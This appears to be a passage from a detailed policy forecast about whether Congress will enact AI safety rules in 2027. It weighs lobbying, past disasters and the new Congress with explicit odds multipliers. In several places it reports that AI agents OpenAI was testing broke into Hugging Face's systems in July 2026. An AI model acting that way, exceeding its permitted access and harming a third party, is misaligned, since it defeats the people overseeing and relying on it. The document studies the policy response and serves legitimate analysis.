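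Smaller amounts could matter more if they reach senators whose votes could decide a bill. Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and Leading the Future announced $2 million in September for Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana and South Dakota. How such senators respond to a particular bill will be better evidence for a forecast than the network's national total.

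Meta started two super PACs of its own in 2025. One pledged "tens of millions" of dollars for AI-friendly candidates in state races across the country, and the other focuses on California. Their spending matters mainly for forecasts of state law. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to a challenger the group supported. It also plans to oppose industry-backed candidates in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

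### What lobbying changed in four cases

#### The veto of SB 1047

Lobbying changed the text of California's SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August 2024 legislators adopted several. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill, but the legislature passed it.

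We can only infer whether their opposition caused the veto. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how dangerous their uses were. Opponents had made similar arguments, but he could have reached that view without them. LaCasse notes that two AI auditing bills Newsom signed in 2026 lack SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

#### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

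In July 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium. The vote margin exaggerates how unpopular it was, because Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

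Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agrees that companies clearly lost that fight, but she credits lobbying for the government's reliance on mild signals instead of enforceable rules (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on the Financial Times). Her explanation is also an inference. Even with much less lobbying, the government would probably have enacted few binding rules, given the 60-vote threshold and the administration's own preference for light regulation.

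#### The amendments to the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act became law in a weaker form than the legislature had passed. The legislature's version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. She presented it as building on California's law.

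Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores in November 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature. Given the timing, industry pressure plausibly weakened the law, but Hochul also had an ordinary reason to match California, since companies would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules. Bores lost six months after she signed, so only the threat of his defeat could have affected the text.

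#### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI lobbied for a law in September 2026, and the effect of that lobbying is the hardest to isolate. On the day of Lehane's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". The next day, Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. But its sources attributed the talks largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

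A week later, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena reports. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so Congress had reasons to act apart from OpenAI's lobbying. No federal safety law had passed by 4 December. The email is documented, but there is no good evidence that it changed anyone's vote. OpenAI's support may still affect what a later bill contains, since sponsors like to say that a leading developer finds the rules acceptable.

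### Adjusting a base rate without counting lobbying twice

Base rates from past Congresses already include the lobbying of their time, so the right adjustment is a ratio:

multiplier = effect of lobbying on this bill / average effect of lobbying in the reference class

Each effect is an odds multiplier, measured against a world without lobbying. Suppose lobbying multiplies the odds of an AI safety bill by 0.6, the figure from the climate bill, and typical lobbying in the reference class multiplies them by 0.8. The adjustment is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which lowers a base rate of 10% to 7.7%. If lobbying has the same effect on the AI bill as in the reference class, the adjustment is 1 and the base rate doesn't change.

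If the starting estimate leaves out lobbying, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the full 0.6, which turns 10% into 0.6/9.6, or about 6%. The full 0.6 is also nearly right if lobbying had almost no effect in the reference class, as Kang found for the average energy policy. But then the forecaster needs a good reason to believe the AI bill faces a campaign as effective as the one against the climate bill.

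In choosing the ratio, it helps to consider how much money companies are spending and how one-sided it is. The figures above give no reason to think AI safety bills face unusually heavy lobbying. The money is also less one-sided than it may appear. Anthropic now spends about as much on lobbying as Nvidia does, and Public First spent more on elections than Leading the Future did. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overlooked Anthropic when he said of the latest lobbying figures that "all the money" favored no regulation.

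The White House is still the industry's strongest ally against strict rules. But a stage-by-stage forecast already includes the chance that the president refuses to sign, so lowering the lobbying multiplier to account for his opposition would count it twice.

### One multiplier for any law, another for a strict one

Lobbying can make a law more likely while weakening it. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to help pass a federal disclosure bill, but the same companies may resist mandatory testing, a power to stop releases, or large fines. A forecaster who applies the same multiplier to the chance that any law passes and the chance that it includes these stricter provisions will get at least one of them wrong.

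For the twelve months from December 2026, a multiplier of 1.1 for any safety statute is reasonable, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.5. It is close to 1 because support from OpenAI and Anthropic roughly offsets opposition from Leading the Future. For a strict statute, 0.7 is better, with a range of 0.5 to 1, mainly because SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models failed to become law, while disclosure duties passed in California and New York. These multipliers are judgments based on few cases.

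Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of any federal safety statute, including a 4% chance of a strict one. The adjustments are:

- Any statute: odds of 0.111 × 1.1 = 0.122, a probability of 10.9%.
- Strict statute: odds of 0.042 × 0.7 = 0.029, a probability of 2.8%.

The chance of a weaker statute rises from 6% to 8.1%, and the strict law's share of the total probability falls from 40% to about 26%. The probability of a strict law can never exceed the probability of a law of any kind, which is a useful check on more extreme multipliers.

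The 1.1 multiplier is based on the assumption that the leading bill would replace at least some state rules. Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would replace only weaker ones, so companies would gain much less from it. If a bill like hers became the only serious proposal, 0.8 would be a better multiplier for any statute, and the 10% would fall to 8.2%.

### When lobbying follows a bill's prospects

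Companies also lobby more when a law becomes more likely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter rise in spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. If that is right, a forecaster who lowers her estimate whenever spending rises may be moving it in the wrong direction.

The energy policies Kang studied show how large this effect can be. Taken at face value, the odds of passing were 1.7 times as high for policies that had opponents. That figure already includes whatever the opponents' lobbying achieved, so applying a separate multiplier for lobbying would count that lobbying twice.

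If a forecaster's estimate already accounts for the Hugging Face attack, the September negotiations and the election, it also accounts for the main reasons companies are spending more on lobbying, and she should add only the effect of the lobbying itself. If spending jumps and nothing public explains it, companies may know about private negotiations, and she should raise her estimate a little. Filings rarely give such early warning because they are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so the public first saw July's spending in October.

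Nvidia's experience is another reason to give spending alone little weight. In 2025 its lobbying, with White House support, helped keep the Gain AI Act out of the defense bill. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent a record amount, yet negotiators agreed in December to put chip limits in this year's bill. In between, a scandal broke over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia also looked for Democratic lobbyists after the election, which was a response to its weaker position.

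### Signs that should change the estimate

A company's position on a specific text is more useful than its spending. The multipliers below are rough judgments for 2027, and they apply only to news that the forecast doesn't already reflect.

| New evidence | Odds of any safety statute | Odds of a strict statute |
|---|---|---|
| Several large developers endorse the full text of a disclosure bill | × 1.5 | × 1 |
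| A large developer endorses a bill with mandatory testing or a power to stop releases | × 1.3 | × 2 |
| A major technology trade group accepts a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Sponsors remove audits or large fines to win industry support | × 1.5 | × 0.4 |
| Leading the Future starts advertising against a bill's sponsors | × 0.9 | × 0.7 |
| A company publishes general principles for regulation | × 1 | × 1 |
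| Quarterly lobbying rises for reasons already in the forecast | × 1 | × 1 |

OpenAI's September statement belongs in the row for general principles because, as LaCasse describes it, the company asked for national requirements without naming a bill. If OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's final text, that would be much stronger evidence, because the company would then find it awkward to oppose the bill over details.

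Several of these signs could come from a single deal. If sponsors drop audits on Monday and three developers endorse the bill on Tuesday, a forecaster should use 1.5 once for any statute and 0.4 for a strict one. The next two sets of quarterly filings are due on 20 January and 20 April 2027. Forecasters should look mainly for which companies name the new Congress's bills, so that they can check those companies' public statements on them.

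## How incidents change the chance of new rules

A serious incident probably doubles the odds of a binding statute in the following year, but the evidence is so weak that the true effect could be zero or several times larger. The effect looks larger in famous disasters, mainly because people remember the ones that led to laws. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems, and in September AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction. Congress responded with bills, hearings and new caucuses, but by 4 December it had not passed an AI safety statute.

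### What theory says about timing

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. When the three line up, they open a "policy window", a period when advocates can push a proposal through. An election can open a window without any incident. Windows close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail and give up, or find that nobody has a workable proposal. On this view, a law should come within months of a window opening if the text already exists, and otherwise may have to wait for the next window.

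Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. Attention therefore peaks at once. The event gives groups that want change a strong argument, while their opponents try to present it as an exception. Whether a law follows depends on whether organized groups keep pressing for it after the news coverage ends. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, only partly fits this definition. It was sudden and rare, but nobody died, and OpenAI could describe it as something that happened during an internal test.

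In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays nearly fixed for long periods and then changes a lot in a short time. A small group of officials and companies controls an issue until outsiders redefine it and take it to a new committee, agency or court. A single incident or several small ones may start this process. The change can come years after the incidents, and it often lasts because it creates new institutions.

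If they are right, an average yearly rate averages over two different kinds of year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a law is 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in the other. The average is 5%. An incident that raises the chance of being in a 32% year from 10% to 30% raises the chance of a law to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32%, or 11%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, even though the incident did not persuade any particular legislator.

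### Twelve well-known incidents

The criteria for counting past cases must not depend on how those cases ended. Here an incident counts if it happened or came to light suddenly, exposed serious harm, led the national news and involved conduct that Congress could regulate. The waiting time runs from when the American public learned of the incident to the first federal statute that gave private companies or people a new enforceable duty meant to prevent the same kind of harm.

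| Incident | First qualifying statute | Months | Text drafted before the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects, July 1962 | Kefauver-Harris drug amendments | 3 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | Emergency planning rules in a nuclear authorization act | 15 | No |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 | Yes |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, for its duties on banks | 1.5 | Partly |
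| Enron bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 | No |
| Lehman Brothers collapse, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | No |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | None within 24 months | – | No |
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | None within 24 months | – | Yes |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Aircraft certification act | 22 | No |
| Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, May 2021 | Cyber incident reporting act | 10 | Partly |
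| East Palestine train derailment, February 2023 | None within 24 months | – | No |
| Uvalde school shooting, May 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | 1 | Partly |

Congress passed a qualifying statute within 12 months in five of the twelve cases (42%) and within 24 months in nine (75%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-month figure runs from 15% to 72%.

The shares also depend on which laws count and which date each incident is measured from. Eight months after the Equifax breach, Congress made credit bureaus offer free credit freezes. That law doesn't count here because it limits the damage from stolen data but doesn't make anyone protect the data. Counting it would raise the shares to 50% and 83%. Measuring Boeing from the first crash, in October 2018, would make the time to the statute 26 months and cut the 24-month share to 67%.

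The cases give some support to Kingdon's claim about ready proposals. Congress acted within a year in four of the six cases where at least part of the text already existed, and in one of the six where none did. If drafting made no difference, a split favoring drafted bills at least this much would still occur about one time in eight. The "partly" category is also loose, and easy to apply generously when a law has passed.

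An incident may get a pending bill passed even if the bill addresses a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years attacking high drug prices when the thalidomide story broke. Congress dropped his main price provisions and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide's problem was that it harmed babies in the womb, and American regulators had never approved it for sale.

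Some laws passed only after a second incident. The accounting bill that followed Enron was struggling in the Senate until the phone company WorldCom revealed an enormous fraud in June 2002. Three weeks later, the Senate passed the bill with no votes against.

Agencies with existing powers often moved first. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Congress took ten months to pass the statute, and its reporting duty depended on a further rule. The responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. Deepwater Horizon counts as a failure in the table, but the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling within six weeks and tightened its safety rules that autumn.

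### Lists that include the forgotten cases

The twelve incidents all satisfy the inclusion rule, but so would many others. People writing about regulation choose these twelve because they are famous, and an incident often stays famous because a law followed. Suppose 10 of 100 serious incidents lead to a law within a year, and writers remember 80% of those 10 and 15% of the other 90. They will remember 8 incidents that led to a law and 13.5 that didn't, and conclude that 37% of serious incidents lead to a law within a year, nearly four times the true rate.

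One remedy is to include every case above a fixed threshold. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health lists American coal-mining disasters by number of deaths. From 1975 to 2010, eight disasters each killed at least ten people, counting the two Scotia mine explosions of March 1976 as one. Congress passed a mine safety statute within 12 months of only one of them, the Sago explosion of January 2006, and within 24 months of one more, Scotia. Other fatal accidents followed Sago that spring, and the president signed the law less than a month after the last of them. The deadliest of the eight, at Upper Big Branch in 2010, killed 29 miners and led to no new statute.

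Mass shootings give a similar result. Nine shootings between 1980 and 2023 each killed at least 20 people, and only Uvalde led within a year to a federal statute that put new limits on private gun buyers and sellers. The table includes Uvalde but not Las Vegas, Orlando or Sandy Hook, where more people died. Laws on government record-keeping followed two of the nine, but these don't meet the definition.

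Together these lists contain two statutes in 17 cases, or 12%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 36%. The lists are better evidence of how much relying on memory inflates the rate than of the right rate for AI, because mining is an old industry with its own regulator and guns divide the parties much more than AI does.

The same bias can affect news analysis. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that cooperation between the parties happens most commonly in crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that Congress passed with votes from both parties after the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But he doesn't list crises that led to no new laws, and both parties had wanted infrastructure spending long before 2021.

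### Congress after the summer of 2026

In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill might not have covered the breach that inspired it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

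A second wave of attention came in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing the bill. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one idea was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

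Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill in 2025 to set up a federal program to assess advanced AI. They wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, arguing that agents' attacks on public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Solender reports that Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposals but lacked the political support to act.

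By 16 September, Congress had little chance left to act before the election. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes Senator John Kennedy's plan to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. His version would leave companies in control of the switch. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely in the lame-duck session. Two weeks later, the Klobuchar-Cruz talks had stalled. Cruz said the parties still had not agreed, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

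Hawley held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed. But Hawley wanted strict liability for developers, while the White House and much of his party preferred voluntary commitments. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

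Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy then announced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. It would also cover users who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This bill fits what happened in July much better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A growing number of bills is weak evidence that a law is near, since sponsors who can't agree on one text often write several.

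#### Public concern and the votes in Congress

Crowell & Moring noted an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, and voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

Even on data centers, public pressure did not produce a law before the election. The House voted 417 to 3 for a modest bill on who pays for grid upgrades, but it failed in the Senate on 30 September with 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that Democrats thought the bill too weak and knew that passing it could help its Republican sponsor keep his seat. An incident close to an election can make a bill harder to pass, because each party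 would rather campaign on the issue than share credit for a law.

That motive weakened after the election. The permitting law, which also deals with data centers' power costs, passed with 15 Senate Democrats' votes, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Government funding was due to run out after 11 December, and negotiating an extension took up much of Congress's remaining attention.

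Lawmakers also set up the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to investigate the causes of incidents quickly and report to Congress. Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, with staff and subpoena power. Baumgartner and Jones would expect such a committee to matter more than a caucus, because it could take the issue away from the committees that have controlled it. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee chairs lobbied against a select committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing Senate committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He also hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

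#### A scandal that moved faster

Unlike the July breach, the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive was soon followed by progress on legislation. The New York Times broke the story on 29 October, and 35 days later the chip limits had received final approval for inclusion in the defense bill.

Members had introduced the main chip bills well before the scandal, and the Senate passed them as part of the defense bill. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. Members had also drafted AI safety bills, but no leader had reserved a place for them in a must-pass bill, and Johnson had warned against burdening the industry. The same Congress responded to both AI stories within five months, and the two cases differed more in how ready the bills were and whether leaders supported them than in how much alarm the stories caused. As of 4 December,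 the chip limits had not yet become law.

#### How much the failure tells a forecaster

By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure without a new law. Congress had legislated that quickly after only three of the twelve famous incidents, so even if AI resembled those cases, there was a 75% chance of no law by this point. Based on the lists of mining disasters and shootings, the chance was 94%. The lack of a law therefore favors the lower estimates by only 0.94/0.75, or about 1.25 to one. The stalled Senate talks are somewhat stronger evidence, because several interested senators tried and could not agree.

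### How forecasts moved

Published forecasts changed little around the July breach. On 9 May, traders on Manifold, using Metaculus' criteria, gave a binding AI safety rule in 2026 a 26% chance. Metaculus' own forecast was 21% on 26 July, five days after OpenAI's disclosure. Some decline was expected, because the time left in the year had fallen from 236 days to 158. With no news and a constant daily chance of a rule, 26% would have fallen to about 18%. At 21%, the odds were about 1.2 times what the passage of time alone would suggest.

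The comparison is rough because the two crowds were different and the increase also reflects everything else that happened in between, including the order on voluntary testing and the export directive to Anthropic. Metaculus displayed two leading factors on 26 July, and neither was the breach. Many forecasters probably had not revised their estimates in five days, and the September warnings had not yet come.

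News of a possible presidential order had moved the Manifold market much more in May. That was reasonable, because an incident gives people in power a reason to act but is little evidence of whether they intend to.

A similar calculation applies to the September reports. A forecaster who read on 10 September that a Senate bill might appear within a week could have given it a 50% chance of being introduced, then 20% of passing the Senate by early January, 30% of passing the House and 30% of being signed. The product is 0.9%. The talks could have doubled or tripled the bill's chance, but from a very low level. A forecaster who instead asked "Is Congress finally taking AI seriously?" would have given a much higher number.

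### Lobbying after an incident

Once a law looks likely, companies gain less from blocking every bill and more from shaping the one that passes. In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews.

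The draft would also limit what the government can do. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable danger of soon killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in losses. The draft would also override some state laws. If it had been in force in June, the government presumably could not have cut off access to Anthropic's models with a letter from the commerce secretary.

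The proposal's ideas come from a framework that Anthropic published in June, so the July breach does not explain the whole proposal. The breach and the September warnings may have made legislators more willing to read the framework, which is the role Kingdon gives to a crisis.

A bill can also lose votes because companies support it. At the September hearing, Hawley objected to AI companies "writing the regulations" and to an antitrust exemption that he said they wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He is one of the few Republican senators who openly favor strict rules, so a bill's sponsors will probably need his vote to end debate, and they may not get it with a draft that satisfies Anthropic.

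Delay usually helps the companies that want no law. Senators introduced a bipartisan rail safety bill within four weeks of the East Palestine derailment, and it cleared a Senate committee in May 2023, but it never got a floor vote. The railroads were still lobbying on the bill long after news coverage of the derailment had ended. Even an enacted law can be weakened as time passes. The 2018 statute that gave people free credit freezes after the Equifax breach also relaxed parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, ten years after the financial crisis that led Congress to pass that act.

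Stronger opposition can cancel part of an incident's effect. If an incident doubles the odds of a law but provokes lobbying as effective as the campaign over the 2009 climate bill, which multiplied the odds by 0.6, the net multiplier is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. Multipliers from past incidents already include the effect of lobbying, because companies lobbied after those incidents too. Reducing them again for the industry's response would count that effect twice.

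### A multiplier and how fast it fades

The coal-mining disasters allow a direct estimate because Congress passed two major mine safety laws from 1975 to 2011, one within a year after a disaster and one at another time. About 7.7 of those 37 years fell within 12 months after one of the eight disasters, and 29.3 did not. The rates are 1/7.7 and 1/29.3 laws a year, or yearly chances of 12% and 3.4%, so a disaster multiplied the odds of a law by about four.

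That comparison is wrong for most forecasts, because a base rate is an average over all years, including years with incidents. The average chance of a mine safety law over the whole period was 5.3% a year. Compared with that average, a recent disaster multiplied the odds by 2.5.

Each group contains only one law, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is very wide, from about 0.05 to 300. Disasters could even make laws less likely. Comparing the 42% chance of a law after the famous incidents with the 12% yearly chance that policy changes on a contested issue in Washington gives a multiplier of about 5. That figure is inflated because people are more likely to remember incidents that led to laws. The small change in forecasts between May and July gives a multiplier of 1.2, but it reflects what people expected rather than what Congress did.

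Just after a serious AI incident, a forecaster can reasonably multiply the odds of a federal safety statute over the following twelve months by 2, with a range from 1 to 5.

The rate at which the effect fades is even harder to estimate. Congress legislated on three of the twelve famous incidents in the first three months, a chance of 25%. It legislated on two of the other nine over the next nine months, or about 8% a quarter, and on four of the remaining seven in the second year, or about 19% a quarter. The fall within the first year suggests that the effect halves every four months, but the second-year figure suggests that halving takes about three and a half years. Public attention fades much faster than that, but complicated laws like Dodd-Frank take a long time to write.

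A half-life of one year lies near the middle of these estimates on a multiplicative scale. If M is the initial multiplier, its value after t months is then:

multiplier = 1 + (M − 1) × 0.5^(t/12)

By 4 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, an initial multiplier of 2 has fallen to about 1.8. The stalled Senate talks justify a further cut to about 1.5, with a plausible range of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a starting probability of 5% to 7.3%.

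Two other adjustments could count the same events again. The lobbying multiplier of 1.1 for any safety statute depends partly on OpenAI's support for national rules, which it announced seven weeks after disclosing the breach. The Democratic majorities are also partly due to voters' worries about AI. A forecaster who raises her estimate for company support and for the election should use a multiplier below 1.5 for the incidents.

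The multiplier does not apply to executive action. Agencies that responded to the famous incidents usually did so within weeks, and the government's June directive came soon after officials learned of a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. The Hugging Face breach happened more than four months ago, so it probably now has almost no effect on the chance of a similar directive.

A new incident would raise the chance of binding rules again. No AI incident disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so one that did would be more serious than any disclosed in 2026 and might deserve a multiplier of 4 or 5. The effect would also depend on timing. WorldCom's collapse had such a large effect in 2002 because a bill was already waiting in the Senate. An equally serious AI incident would have more effect if a bill had already cleared committee than it would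 in January, when every bill has to start again.

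## A worked forecast for the twelve months from December 2026

In this illustrative calculation, Congress has about a 7% chance of putting safety duties on frontier developers between 4 December 2026 and 4 December 2027. The chance rises to about 13% if an executive order with the same effect also counts. The chance of a statute with binding duties on any kind of AI developer or deployer, including companies that offer chatbots to children, is about 17%. Most of the inputs are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

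### What the election changed

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The table shows what share of Republicans they would need at each step if every member voted and all Democrats voted the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
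| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 of 176 (18%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

Democrats may not all vote the same way. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, noted that the party had just won in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where it hadn't won a Senate race in decades. The sponsors of an AI bill need one more Republican vote for each new Democratic senator from such a state who opposes it.

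A bill with 60 to 66 votes in the Senate can pass, but that is too few to override a veto by Trump. One proposed change to the Senate's rules would bring more bills to a vote but do little to reduce their dependence on him. It would give bipartisan bills a faster route from committee to the floor but require two thirds, rather than the usual 60 votes, to pass them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*.

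The exit polls are better evidence of what voters think about data centers than about frontier models. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of respondents to NBC's poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% would oppose one in their own community. The economy, gas prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against local data centers. The new permitting law already addresses part of this opposition, so the polls justify only a small increase in the forecast.

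### The agenda of the new Congress

Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, promised "comprehensive legislation". But his record is a reason for caution. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that when he last led a Senate majority, bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties.

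The proposals vary widely in strictness. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software designed to get around their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. The bipartisan House proposal from November is also called the SAFE AI Act, but it is only an outline, so a committee can't vote on it. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

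The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further, barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place. Each bill has less than a 1% chance of becoming law in these twelve months, since it would need votes from at least four Republican senators and then either Trump's signature or a veto override. The bills could still affect other legislation, by making outside audits look moderate or by making it harder for Democrats to agree on anything less than a ban.

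Some popular bills would not count as binding rules even if they passed. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The bill creates no duty for companies unless another provision requires them to follow those standards.

Democrats also disagree about which committee should write the law. Hickenlooper asked for a Senate select committee. Chris Van Hollen, who lost to Schumer, wanted a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluations of leading developers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Schumer has not said where he stands. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wants to see specifics first. Even Van Hollen's committee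 would have left existing committees to draft laws, so creating a new committee would barely change the chance of a law within a year.

### What Trump might sign

Trump posted in September that he would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry, according to *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026). He has also embraced the nickname "Mr Veto" and threatened to reject Democratic bills he considers "insane", though he said he would work with Democrats on some issues. Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy* counts 12 vetoes over his two terms. Congress overrode one of them, his 2020 veto of the annual defense bill.

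He does sign some compromises. The Associated Press reports that when he signed the permitting law, he praised its Democratic sponsors by name and said "bipartisan" might be the most important word in describing it. But that law helps companies build data centers, so his signing it is only weak evidence that he would sign a law restricting the AI they develop there.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it because he wants more military spending and continued funding for the Iran war. But Trump vetoed a defense bill in 2020, and Congress enacted it over his veto.

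### The three wordings

The forecast covers three questions, each for the same twelve months:

- Any AI duty: Will a federal statute place a binding duty on companies because they develop or deploy AI? A children's chatbot law would count.
- Frontier statute: Will a federal statute place a binding safety duty on frontier developers? Reporting, audits, testing or a shutdown capability would be enough.
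- Frontier statute or order: Will such a statute, or an executive order with the same effect, be adopted? A directive to one company, like the one Anthropic received in June, would not count.

None of them counts limits on chip sales.

### From a base rate to stage probabilities

The base rates suggested the lower half of the 3.1% to 8.6% annual range for a window that falls mostly in a first session. The midpoint of that half is about 4.5%.

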